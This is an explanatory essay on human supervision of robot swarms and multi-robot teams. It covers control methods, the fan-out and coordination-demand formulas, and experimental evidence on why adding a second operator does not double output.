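# Why adding human operators does not by itself coordinate a robot swarm

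## What does a person do when supervising a robot swarm?

Human-swarm interaction is the branch of robotics that studies how people direct large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. Its intended uses include search and rescue, environmental monitoring, sea exploration and defence. The robots run mostly on their own while a person supervises them. When they coordinate badly, a common proposal is to give that person more control or to add more people. How much this helps depends on which problems a supervisor can fix.

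In a hypothetical search, twenty small ground robots enter a damaged office building to look for injured people. Two search the same corridor because neither has received the other's map. A third gets stuck on a desk in a doorway and blocks four robots behind it. Five more drift out of radio range and continue as a separate group. An operator sits outside with a map, a wall of camera feeds and a way to send commands.

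The stuck robot is the easiest to help. The operator takes it over and backs it out, but meanwhile nobody is watching the other nineteen. For the two robots in the same corridor, the operator only has to give one of them a new destination, but has to notice them first, and a robot moving normally through rooms already searched doesn't look like a problem. The operator may not be able to help the five lost robots at all, because an order to come back has to travel over the same radio links that broke.

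With real robots, too, some failures are worse than others. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* (around 2012), Sycara and Lewis contrast a ground vehicle that has rolled over with one that keeps exploring an area it has largely covered because it can't get through a narrow gap. The overturned vehicle contributes nothing until someone rights it, which takes a good deal of attention. The other takes less effort to correct and still sends back something useful in the meantime.

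### Swarms, teams and dependence

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, uses "swarm" only for robots that coordinate through local control laws. Each robot acts on its own state and its immediate surroundings, including its neighbours. No robot has a plan for the whole group, whose behaviour emerges from many small interactions. A multi-robot team, by contrast, has explicit goals and plans. Its members can take different roles, and they may cooperate or work separately.

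Flocking is the standard example of a local rule. Craig Reynolds published one in 1987 to animate birds in computer graphics, and Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, use a version of it. At every time step each simulated bird, or "boid", looks at the neighbours within a fixed radius and updates its velocity:

new velocity = old velocity + w₁ × separation + w₂ × alignment + w₃ × cohesion + w₄ × repulsion

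Separation points away from the neighbours, alignment towards their average velocity, and cohesion towards their average position. The fourth term, added for this experiment, pushes the boid away from a helper robot that a person controls. The weights w₁ to w₄ set the strength of each term. No term contains a destination or describes the flock as a whole, so an operator who wants the flock to turn left has no obvious way to specify that in the equation.

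The term "swarm" can be applied too broadly. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca (2026) judges a virtual-reality system for steering three real and six virtual robots to be closer to a multi-robot system than to a true swarm, because every robot depends on one central control station. The term also calls for caution in much of the experimental research on operators, where the robots are largely independent of each other.

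How much the robots depend on each other predicts what a person can add better than the label does. If each robot searches its own region, the robots don't depend on each other, and the operator can deal with them one at a time. Sycara and Lewis conclude that in that case people can control more robots simply by adding operators. Robots that share a building depend on each other weakly. They should not search the same room twice or meet head-on in a doorway, so whoever directs one of them has to keep the others in mind.

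Two robots pushing a box together is the usual example of strong dependence. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator must get the second robot to push the other corner to straighten the path, then return to the first. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010) cites an earlier experiment in which remotely driving just two box-pushing robots took up the operator's whole attention. If each robot had its own operator, the robots would still depend on each other, and the two operators would have to coordinate the pushes between themselves.

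The robots in a swarm depend heavily on each other, but their own rules are supposed to manage this dependence, so one command can in principle serve ten robots or a thousand. Researchers use the term "command complexity" for how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. The operator has to manage the dependence when the rules fail or when a command interferes with them.

### Why have an operator at all

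Kolling and colleagues expect swarms to operate mostly autonomously, but give three reasons for keeping a person involved. The operator can recognise and make up for shortcomings in the robots' autonomy, as with the robot on the desk. The operator may also have information that the robots cannot sense, as when a caretaker phones to say that the east wing was empty. Finally, the goals of a mission can change, for instance from finding people to guiding a rescue crew to them, and then somebody has to tell the robots.

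Robots that navigate better get stuck less often, which weakens the first of these reasons, but they still have no information about the phone call or a change of mind at headquarters. Barca's 2026 list contains all three reasons and adds that the operator can take responsibility for decisions when a swarm does something risky. That last reason would hold even if the operator made the swarm no better at its job. Barca also expects no fully autonomous swarms in unstructured, changing surroundings any time soon, but cites the 2015 survey for this, which is weak evidence about robots in 2026.

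### Four ways to command a swarm

Kolling and colleagues sort control methods into four types, which Barca's review still uses. The flocking rule above makes the differences fairly easy to see.

1. Choosing a behaviour. The operator swaps the entire rule for another from a library, for example from "spread out and cover the building" to "gather at one point". The robots handle obstacles and local coordination until the next switch. This puts little load on the radio network, but the operator has to know what each behaviour will do and when to call for it.
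2. Setting parameters. The rule stays and its weights change. More cohesion makes a flock bunch up like a school of fish, less lets it spread like birds. In one simulated drone system that the 2015 survey describes, the operator adjusts the drones' "personality", including a conformity setting that decides whether a drone follows the operator's hint that a region contains targets. Nobody had tested that system with users, and in practice designers usually fix such parameters before the mission.
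3. Changing the environment. The operator places virtual beacons on the map, and any robot that comes near one attracts, disperses or heads off in a given direction according to the beacon's setting. The influence belongs to the place and lasts until someone removes the beacon.
4. Steering leaders. The operator drives one robot or a few, and the rest react to them as neighbours. In a search for a radiation source, a single remotely driven robot could push others away or send them in one of four directions. A small user study found that swarms with a human operator located the sources significantly better than the fully autonomous swarm.

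The helper in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues is similar to the leader, but it works from outside the flock, like a sheepdog. The researchers have in mind animals that nobody can program or command, such as birds near an airfield or fish in a farm.

Sycara and Lewis compare beacons with another form of control, in which the operator draws a rectangle around some robots and sets their behaviour. In their study, 32 novices helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random locations, in five environments that ranged from open ground to spaces full of obstacles and walls. The participants did better by selecting robots than by placing beacons. The study also tested a simple program that ran without a human operator, in which robots wandered at random unless they came within range of an information source. On open ground, the program beat the human operators. The human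 contribution grew as the surroundings became more cluttered, until operators who selected robots outperformed the program.

This evidence comes from a swarm in the strict sense, but the swarm was simulated and the person was compared with only a modest program. Even so, the person made no improvement where the robots' own rule suited the task.

Selecting robots also creates more work for the operator. Kolling and colleagues observe that studies with complex missions nearly always let the operator split the swarm, and the operator then has several groups to manage. In the worst case, these groups keep interacting with each other.

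### Supervisory control, workload and situation awareness

Engineers call this kind of job supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors the machines, and intervenes occasionally, but otherwise the machines run themselves. In teleoperation, by contrast, the person drives a robot continuously. Barca uses the terms "on the loop" for supervising and "in the loop" for active involvement in low-level decisions, and notes that operators may have to switch between the two during a mission. The closest measure of supervisory control is a scale of automation from 1 (the human controls everything) to 10 (the machine does), on which Kolling and colleagues put human-swarm systems at 7 or higher.

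Yadav and colleagues compared the two kinds of job on the same task. Participants in virtual reality had 90 seconds to herd 25 boids into a pen using a helper. With one interface, they steered the helper by joystick. With the other, they gave short commands (circle left or right, drive, stop), and the helper worked out its own path from the outline of the flock, staying outside it to avoid scattering it. The short commands improved performance and lowered reported workload, even though operators gave up fine control. However, they had only one helper to look after.

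Workload means the mental demand on the operator. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988 and that operators normally fill in after a task. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrospective measure cannot help a system adapt during the mission. Researchers have therefore also tried measuring brain activity, heart-rate variability and pupil size. Another approach is to give the operator a second, unrelated task and measure how much of it gets done, since an operator with less spare attention will do worse on it.

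Hunt and colleagues used a simpler test, in which 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 flocking drones, one of which vanished partway through. Afterwards, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the flock had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to report a workload at least as high as when it had been that size all along. Their accuracy hardly changed. The effects were modest and participants could not command the drones, but the result suggests that neither performance nor the number of robots on the screen is a reliable measure of workload.

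The pressure on an operator also depends on what the robots are doing. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* describes a 2026 experiment in which 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model that helped turn their instructions into plans. Physiological readings stayed comparatively stable when the robots could carry out a task straight away, but pressure rose when a plan failed and the operator had to go back to the language model.

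Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by asking operators to rate their own awareness, although an operator who has missed something may not know it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles rated their awareness on a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique and their workload on the NASA index. Touch signals, with or without visual ones, raised awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not add to workload.

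Wang and colleagues logged how long operators took between selecting a robot and marking a victim on the map, and how many victims appeared on camera without being marked. Lewis, Lee and colleagues concluded from measures like these, in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), that automatic path planning may weaken situation awareness even though it improved the overall result.

### The simulated urban search task

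Several experiments on robot supervision use versions of the same task, and Wang and colleagues' 2010 experiment is a good example. It takes place in USARSim, a search-and-rescue robot simulator built on a computer-game engine. Twenty-four Pioneer P2-AT ground robots enter an office-like hall with many rooms, cluttered with chairs, desks and bricks, where the experimenters have spread victims evenly. The operators see a small picture from every robot's camera, a large picture from the robot they have selected, and a map that the robots build with laser scanners.

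Wang and colleagues divide the operators' work into three subtasks:

- Perceptual search: spotting victims in the camera pictures and marking them on the map. The operator has to select the right robot, usually stop it, find it on the map and work out where the victim lies. If the victim leaves the picture first, it counts as missed.
- Navigation: deciding where the robots go. In the manual condition the operators set waypoints, intermediate destinations for a robot to drive to. In the autonomous condition the robots plan their own paths towards places that promise new information, and share those plans with some nearby robots to avoid collisions and repeated searches.
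- Assistance: taking over a stuck robot and driving it free.

Sixty people with no experience controlling robots worked in pairs, each pair sharing all 24 robots. They trained for 30 minutes, searched for 25 minutes and then filled in the NASA questionnaire. Other experiments used fewer robots. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) compared teams of four, eight and twelve robots, and *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* describes an early test with three.

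The robots in this task form a multi-robot team with weak dependence, not a swarm. The task is a good measure of how people divide their attention between many cameras and a map. It is less informative about how they rescue robots from trouble, because the autonomous robots of 2010 covered about as much ground without human help as with it. Operators ran out of attention most plainly in the manual condition, where some robots never received a waypoint from either operator. The average was 4.26 of the 24 robots according to the paper's results, and 3.13 according to its discussion.

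## How many robots can one person handle?

If two operators can't find the time to give each of 24 robots a single destination, they have too many robots. Much of the pressure to find the right number has come from armed forces. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, 2007) explains that an uncrewed aircraft often needed several operators, and that the military wanted one person to control several aircraft instead. The usual measure is fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working at an acceptable level. Most research on fan-out concerns independent robots, not swarms.

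### The fan-out formula

The formula needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to good performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, ask how many interactions fit into one period of neglect. The operator attends to one robot and then leaves it alone for NT. Every other robot takes IT, so there is time for NT/IT of them. Adding the original robot gives the fan-out:

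FO = 1 + NT/IT

If a robot runs unattended for 5 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, FO = 1 + 5/1 = 6. The operator helps robot A in the first minute, B in the second, and so on up to F in the sixth. By then A's five minutes are over and it needs help again. With a seventh robot, each robot would have to wait a minute before getting help again.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), derive the same formula from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT). In the example this share is one sixth, so six robots take up all of the operator's time.

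The extra 1 in the formula applies only if a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, therefore divide the time a robot is active after a command by the interaction time. Steering a car counts as active time because the car is moving, but setting up a factory robot doesn't because the robot is idle. In the example, the fan-out is 6 if the robot keeps working during its minute of attention and 5 if it stands still.

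A robot's neglect time depends on its environment and on what level of performance is considered acceptable. Clutter, branching corridors, and stricter standards all require the operator to return sooner. A designer can therefore raise a system's fan-out without improving anything, by accepting worse work from each robot.

A team of different robots has no single ratio, so Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose a ground vehicle can run alone for ten minutes and two drones for three minutes each, and every robot needs two minutes of help. Helping both drones takes four minutes, which is well within the ground vehicle's ten. But each drone also has to wait four minutes while the operator helps the other two robots, and it can run alone for only three. One person can't run this team to the chosen standard, even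 though the average neglect time is over five minutes, longer than any robot has to wait.

This is an upper limit, because the operator in the example is busy every second, never studies the map as a whole and never picks the wrong robot.

### Testing the formula in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out with simulated robots that had to find targets in a maze. Their first volunteers worked alone for a fixed payment, and some hardly tried. Olsen and Wood then held races for prize money between groups of eight people. Each person had 18 robots and 10 targets to find, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

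| Robot | Behaviour at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Plans a path around obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better obstacle avoidance raised the fan-out from about one and a half robots to five, and a less cluttered maze raised it to nine. A fan-out measured on robots from 2004 is therefore a poor guide to robots that recover without help more often. The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down, so people could trust them more than real ones.

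The races also tested the formula. If it is right, dividing active time by fan-out should give the same effort per interaction for all three robots, because the controls were the same. In the two competitions in the table, the differences in effort were not statistically significant. The researchers then repeated the harder maze on a smaller display, so that people had to scroll. Effort rose by 25 to 46 percent, and the planning robot's fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97, so an operator could handle about one fewer robot. This time the effort for the simple robot no longer matched that for the other two, and Olsen and Wood concluded that the formula leaves something out, especially when fan-out is very low.

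One thing it leaves out is that interaction time can itself depend on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood think it has at least four parts:

- looking over all the robots and choosing one
- remembering what that robot was doing and what its problem was
- working out what it should do next
- giving the command

Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more to look over, and catching up takes longer when their situations vary more. If having six robots raises the interaction time in the example from 60 seconds to 75, the fan-out drops from 6 to 5. The races offer some support for this. When the researchers varied the speed of the bouncing robot, effort per interaction was about 28 percent lower at the speed where people had the fewest robots running than at the speed where they had the most.

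Neglect time was also hard to measure. The researchers first put a robot at a random place in the maze and timed how long it made progress. This gave values far higher than those seen in use, because people redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or set it only short stretches because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues more broadly that the older models are too optimistic because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. The models also cover only one-to-one interaction.

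### Robots that wait

The basic formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a model of operator capacity has to include these waits, which could even cause the whole system to fail. MIT course slides on their paper list three kinds of wait, and the robot stuck on a desk in the office building could face all three. It waits in a queue while the operator frees another robot. It also waits if the operator lacks situation awareness and is slow to react when it gets stuck. Finally, it waits during the interaction, while the operator works out how to back it off the desk and does so.

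A simple way to allow for the additional waiting is to add it to the interaction time:

FO = 1 + NT/(IT + WT)

With one minute of waiting per interaction, the example becomes 1 + 5/(1 + 1) = 3.5, so an operator who seemed able to handle six robots can now handle only three. The calculation assumes the operator loses the whole minute. That is reasonable if the operator spends it finding out which robot is in trouble. But if the robot is waiting while the operator helps another one, the calculation underestimates how many robots the operator can handle.

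Cummings and Mitchell compared predictions with and without waiting times in a simulation of identical, independent aircraft. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent with their most automated system, which used management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless the operator steps in. This should shorten the queue and the interactions, but the operator still has to notice when to step in.

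Robots also wait longer for help as more are added. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that waits caused by lapses of attention were longer when operators were busier. Each additional robot therefore needs some of the operator's time and can delay help to all the others. Including this relationship in the researchers' simulation made it reproduce the experimental data more accurately and improved its predictions for other teams of vehicles.

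Averages also don't show when several robots need help at once. An operator can manage six robots that each call for help once every six minutes if the calls are evenly spaced, but not if three of the robots are about to drive into a stairwell at the same time. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turned fan-out into a model of overload that changes during the mission. According to the summary in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), the model accounts for simultaneous problems and for how long the operator has before a robot is damaged.

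The interface can reduce this waiting. Sycara and Lewis describe two experiments from 2011 or earlier in which simulated search robots reported their own difficulties. The reports helped, but showing operators one request at a time, in order of arrival, worked less well than showing them the whole list. When some problems took longer to fix than others, putting the shortest job first reduced false victim sightings as much as showing the full list did, and operators missed fewer victims than with the full list.

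### From four robots to twelve

Instead of using the formula, other researchers have added robots until performance stopped improving. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues tested four, eight and twelve robots in a simulated urban search task. Performance rose from four robots to eight and fell from eight to twelve. Workload rose throughout, while performance per robot declined.

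The drop in performance from eight robots to twelve is more serious than a plateau would have been, because the overall result was worse with four more working robots. Olsen and Wood had already warned that robots an operator doesn't need may still take up attention. In a search, the robots may also get in each other's way, but the overall scores can't separate the two effects.

Only three team sizes were tested, so the best number could lie anywhere between five and eleven. Velagapudi and colleagues regard their result as consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots under direct human control. In 2009, Lee and colleagues reported the same rise and fall when operators did the whole search, and also studied its subtasks separately. The two papers share several authors, so they only weakly confirm each other.

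Sycara and Lewis cite human data in which performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, with no sudden failure at the fan-out limit. They suggest that operators adjust their standards, spending longer on a robot and leaving it in better condition when things are quiet, and leaving it alone for longer than usual when they are busy. The fan-out formula assumes one fixed standard, so it doesn't account for this adjustment.

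Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 studies of one person with several robots and found little agreement on a limit. They cite estimates of nine robots in one group of studies and a plateau at about six in another. Few of the researchers had looked for the point at which adding robots stops helping. Only three of the 35 studies gave one person more than twelve robots, so field trials with over 100 robots lie far outside this evidence. The review also excluded military studies and swarms with a common goal.

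### Command complexity

For swarms, it is more useful to ask how fast the operator's effort grows than to look for a single limit. The notation for command complexity comes from computer science, where it describes how the running time of a program grows with the size of its input. Sycara and Lewis illustrate it with uncrewed aircraft:

- Constant effort, written O(1): the operator draws a search area on the map, and the aircraft divide it among themselves. Twenty aircraft take no more commands than five.
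- Effort in proportion to the number of robots, O(n): the operator sets waypoints for each aircraft separately.
- Effort that grows faster than in proportion, O(>n): the operator has to match the waypoints of different aircraft so that they all attack at the same time.

Kolling and colleagues point out that fan-out belongs to the proportional case, because each additional robot needs the same amount of the operator's attention. This depends on the robots performing independent tasks, which Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume in their work on robot teams.

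A constructed case shows what happens when this condition fails. Suppose each robot costs the operator 1 unit of attention and each pair of robots costs 0.2 units, because the operator has to keep the two from colliding or searching the same room. A group of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total cost is

n + 0.2 × n(n − 1)/2

Five robots form 10 pairs and require 7 units: 5 for the robots and 2 for the pairs. Ten robots form 45 pairs and require 10 + 9 = 19 units, which is 2.7 times as many for twice the robots. Twenty robots require 58 units, nearly two thirds of them for the pairs.

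This also limits how much extra operators can help. Suppose one operator has 20 units of attention, enough for ten robots. Two operators have 40 units. If the robots were independent, adding the second operator would raise the number of robots they could handle from 20 to 40. Because pairs of robots also need attention, the number rises only from 10 to 16, even if the operators spend no time talking to each other.

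If a swarm's own rules coordinate every pair of robots, the operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows, though it may still be high. Sycara and Lewis note that a swarm can be hard to command because its designers have fixed its goals and behaviour in advance, leaving the operator only a few simple orders, such as moving to another area.

The effort stops being constant once the operator splits the swarm. Suppose the operator sends one group to the east wing, one to the basement and one to follow a rescue crew, and keeps one in reserve. The operator now has four groups to command, and also six pairs of groups to think about if the groups can run into each other or drift back together. If every group is a single robot, the effort is proportional to the number of robots again. Kolling and colleagues put the complexity of commanding separate groups somewhere between constant and proportional,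 or potentially worse. The effort grows with the number of groups, which depends more on the mission than on the robots.

### Workload in a larger swarm

There is some evidence that adding robots to an undivided swarm doesn't burden the operator. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, a master's thesis from Brigham Young University, Pendleton (2013) found that operator workload stayed stable as the swarm grew, though it changed with the style of interaction.

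By contrast, Velagapudi and colleagues found that every increase in the number of robots raised the workload. The difference fits the theory, because Pendleton's operators had a small set of inputs that changed the behaviour of many robots at once, whereas the people in the search task controlled their robots directly. For a swarm, then, the control method may matter more to the operator than whether there are 50 robots or 100.

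But workload is only part of Velagapudi's result, and stable workload alone doesn't show that a larger swarm gets more done. An operator can be comfortable while a large swarm is stuck in a doorway. Fan-out also depends on the assumption that robots do worse the longer a person ignores them, but some swarms do better if the operator waits before giving the next command.

### Coordination demand

Fan-out is the wrong measure when the operator has to coordinate the robots. For example, an operator with two box-pushing robots can't wait for one robot's own performance to decline before attending to it. *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams* (Wang and Lewis, 2007) extended the neglect-time model to this situation, and *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) extended it to teams with different kinds of robots.

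They split a robot's neglect time into two parts. Occupied time (OT) is the time the operator spends on other robots to keep them in step with this one, and free time (FT) is the rest. Coordination demand (CD) is the share of neglect time that is occupied:

CD = ΣOT/NT = 1 − ΣFT/NT

The sums cover all the occupied or free stretches within one period of neglect. If a robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and the operator spends 15 of them adjusting its partner, its coordination demand is 15/60 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the robot needs no coordination, and 1 means it leaves the operator no free time. Adding the robot's own interaction time to the top and bottom of the fraction gives the team's attention demand. If that interaction takes 20 seconds, the attention demand is (20 + 15)/(20 + 60), or about 44 percent of the operator's time.

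In the box-pushing experiment, 14 people with no experience controlling robots used two robots to push a simulated box along a hallway. They also had a simple matching task to do whenever they were free. When they drove the robots by remote control, none managed any of the matching task, and coordination demand was 1. With waypoints they could set both robots moving at the same time, and demand fell well below 1, to around 0.2 for some operators.

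The robots pushed the same box in both cases and depended on each other just as much. Longer commands were enough to give the operator some free time. A four-wheeled robot paired with a weaker three-wheeled one needed significantly more attention than two identical robots did, because their unequal pushes kept turning the box. This took away some of the operator's free time.

A second experiment, with 19 people, used a looser form of cooperation. Only the three explorer robots could map the damaged building, using laser scanners, and only the three inspector robots had cameras. To mark a victim, the operator needed an inspector to see the person in an area that an explorer had already mapped. In one version the explorers could scan 20 metres ahead, and in another they could scan 5 metres. In a third, they had the 5-metre scanner but followed the inspectors automatically.

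The automatic pairs sharply reduced the inspectors' coordination demand, and operators spent less time on control. Operators also found slightly more victims than with the short scanner alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. With the longer scanner, operators explored more of the building and found more victims, but the explorers' coordination demand rose. Each new stretch of map gave the operator more places to send inspectors.

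High coordination demand can therefore be a sign of useful work, and low demand can be a sign of neglect. The measure is better at showing where an operator's time goes than whether it is used well. In one typical run with the long scanner, demand was low, at 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, partly because the operator was ignoring some of the six robots. The researchers had expected demand to be related to the number of victims found, but it was not. They suspect that strategy, such as choosing which area to search next, mattered more.

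### Is the ratio the right target?

The human-factors researcher Peter Hancock and colleagues have objected that the ratio of operators to robots is the wrong target. An organisation searching for survivors has no particular interest in how many robots each person controls, and aiming for a higher number may harm the search.

Olsen and Goodrich had pointed out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In the maze races, for example, Olsen and Wood's bouncing robot had a fan-out of 4.44 at its slowest speed and 1.62 at its fastest, which was five times as fast. But multiplying the average number of moving robots by their speed suggests that the fast robots covered about 1.8 times as much ground in the same time, despite their lower fan-out. This estimate is rough, since some of that movement was probably wasted.

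Defenders of fan-out can answer that they never meant it to replace the mission's result as a measure. Olsen and Goodrich list fan-out as one of six measures and put task effectiveness first. They include the others because a designer can't tell from a poor result alone what to change. In the races with the smaller display, for instance, fan-out and active time together showed that the interface, not the robots, was at fault.

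Crandall and colleagues estimate neglect and interaction times from experiments with a single robot, so a designer can also use fan-out to reject an impossible team before building it. A rescue service with twelve robots and two operators needs to estimate whether two operators are enough, and even an upper limit on how many robots they can handle is useful.

These answers are useful for robots that work independently but much less useful for swarms, where almost any ratio of robots to operators is possible. One person can send 200 robots across a field with a single command but may struggle to manage four groups of five in a building. A planner can't predict from the number of robots alone which job will need a second operator.

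## Why does a second operator not double the team's output?

If a job needs more attention than one operator has, a second operator brings as much again, and it seems reasonable to expect twice the output. Psychologists had studied the same expectation in other kinds of group work long before anyone applied it to robots. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, argued that what a group achieves depends on its task, on its members' resources and motivation, and on how they coordinate. In a 1972 book he put this into a formula:

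actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty process

A team's potential productivity is the most its members could produce on a given task. The part of that output they lose by working together is usually called process loss. Two operators can therefore produce less than double for two reasons. They may get in each other's way, which training or a better interface can reduce. Or the task itself may not allow twice the output, however well they cooperate.

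Steiner also separated tasks that people can divide from tasks they can't. In an example from the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a group can divide the packing for a river trip but can't split lifting a boat into separate jobs. Supervising robots involves both kinds of task. Two people can watch twenty camera feeds by taking ten each, but adding a second person doesn't halve the time it takes to back one robot off a desk.

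### How operators lose output

Operators have to talk to each other, and that takes time away from the robots. Suppose each operator spends a tenth of the mission talking to each colleague. Two operators then do 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the work of one. Five do 5 × 0.6 = 3 times as much, because each has four colleagues. A sixth adds nothing, since 6 × 0.5 is also 3.

Two operators also duplicate work. If both notice the same stuck robot and open its camera, the second diagnosis adds nothing. Studies of other groups have found further losses, such as people working less hard when others share the task. But Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin examine conditions under which people work harder in a group, so working together isn't always a net loss.

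Two operators can also give the same robot contradictory commands. Suppose one sends a robot to the east wing, and a minute later the other sees it passing an unsearched room and sends it in there. If the robot obeys the latest command, the first operator, now busy elsewhere, still thinks it is heading to the east wing. By the time they sort this out, both have given their attention to a robot that has searched neither place.

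When robots work together, one such command can affect several of them. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), nine pairs of operators directed nine real robots that pushed objects across a laboratory floor. The robots obeyed the latest command from either operator. If an operator pulled one robot out of a group that was moving an object, the others stopped until that robot reached its new position.

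The alternative is to lock each robot to one operator at a time. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) describes a system of "leases" and a test of it with 18 pairs of operators and three simulated robots. An operator holds the lease on a robot while opening its control panel, giving it a task or driving it. The robot then appears in red on the other operator's display, and the other operator can't command it until the holder stops using it.

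The leases prevented simultaneous commands to the same robot throughout the experiment. However, two operators can still create a conflict by sending different robots to the same room. The leases also prevent an operator who sees a colleague's robot heading for trouble from taking it over while the colleague's lease is active.

### An experiment with one operator or two

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, directly compared one operator with two. In a simulated bomb-disposal exercise, 16 of their 48 paid participants worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Nine of the pairs were married couples and seven were friends.

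The exercise had two versions, each with eight lone operators and eight pairs. In the bombs-only version, each lone operator or pair had six bomb-sniffing robots and had to find twelve bombs in five buildings. In the mixed version, they also had eight mine-sweeping robots, for 14 in total, and had to find six bombs indoors and 65 mines outdoors.

All the robots could plan a path to a chosen point, but the bomb-sniffers couldn't search by themselves. They showed the operator a colour gradient near a bomb, and most people drove them by hand from there. The mine-sweepers searched any area the operator drew on the map, although they could get stuck on obstacles. The robots worked independently of each other, so this was a multi-robot team and not a swarm.

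Partners saw the same map and the results of each other's commands, and they could write to each other in a chat window. Either partner could command any robot, and each robot followed the last command it received. Whetten and colleagues don't report how often partners contradicted each other.

The researchers compared results after 20 minutes. They divided each pair's result by two, so a pair had to find twice as much as a lone operator to get the same score. The table also gives the pairs' totals.

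| Measure | One operator | Each member of a pair | Pair in total | Pair relative to one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bombs-only version (of 12) | 5 | 3.56 | 7.12 | 1.42 times |
| Mines found, mixed version (of 65) | 28 | 15.25 | 30.5 | 1.09 times |
| Robots under control, bombs-only version (of 6) | 3.47 | 2.19 | 4.38 | 1.26 times |

On average, the second operator added about two bombs in one version and two or three mines in the other. But the difference in bombs per person between pairs and single operators was not statistically significant (p = 0.192). Equal numbers per person would mean that pairs found twice as many bombs, so the experiment can't rule out doubling. It also doesn't establish that pairs find more bombs than single operators, because the researchers didn't test the difference in totals.

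The shortfall in mines is much larger, though Whetten and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also report no bomb counts for the mixed version, so the pairs may have made up for the shortfall by finding more bombs.

The drop in robots per person was highly significant (p = 0.0004), but the pairs could not have doubled the lone operator's 3.47 robots, because that would have taken almost seven and there were only six. The other two measures also left little room for doubling. A pair would have had to find 10 of the 12 bombs or 56 of the 65 mines to double a lone operator's output.

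### Limits in the task

Whetten and colleagues attribute the result for bombs to task saturation, the point at which adding robots no longer improves performance. There were five buildings to search, so a sixth robot had to enter a building where another was already working. A second operator who keeps more robots moving is then mostly adding robots to buildings that already have one.

Saturation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The average pair controlled 4.38 robots, fewer than the number of buildings, and missed almost five bombs. Process loss could have produced the same result. Telling the two apart would require repeating the experiment with, say, ten buildings and more robots. If saturation was the cause, the pairs' lead over lone operators should grow.

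For the mines, the researchers propose a different limit, which they call task diffusion, where the task becomes harder and less relevant the longer the operators work on it. Most of the mines lay near the building entrances, and the participants knew this. These mines were easy to find and mattered most, because the bomb-sniffers couldn't safely start until they were gone. The rest were scattered across the map.

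A constructed example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one operator clears 24 easy mines at 2 per minute, after which the rate drops to one every 2 minutes. In 20 minutes, a lone operator clears the easy mines in 12 minutes and finds 4 more in the remaining 8, for a total of 28. Two operators who lose no time to coordination work twice as fast, so they clear the easy mines in 6 minutes and find 14 more in the remaining 14, for a total of 38. The second operator raises the total by only about a third, even with no process loss.

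In the same example, the pair makes the entrances safe in half the time, a benefit that the number of mines found after 20 minutes doesn't measure. A bomb squad waiting outside may care more about that speed than about the count.

If saturation or diffusion causes a shortfall, adding a third operator to the same five buildings won't help either. The additional person needs another area to search or a different job.

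### Lower workload and specialisation

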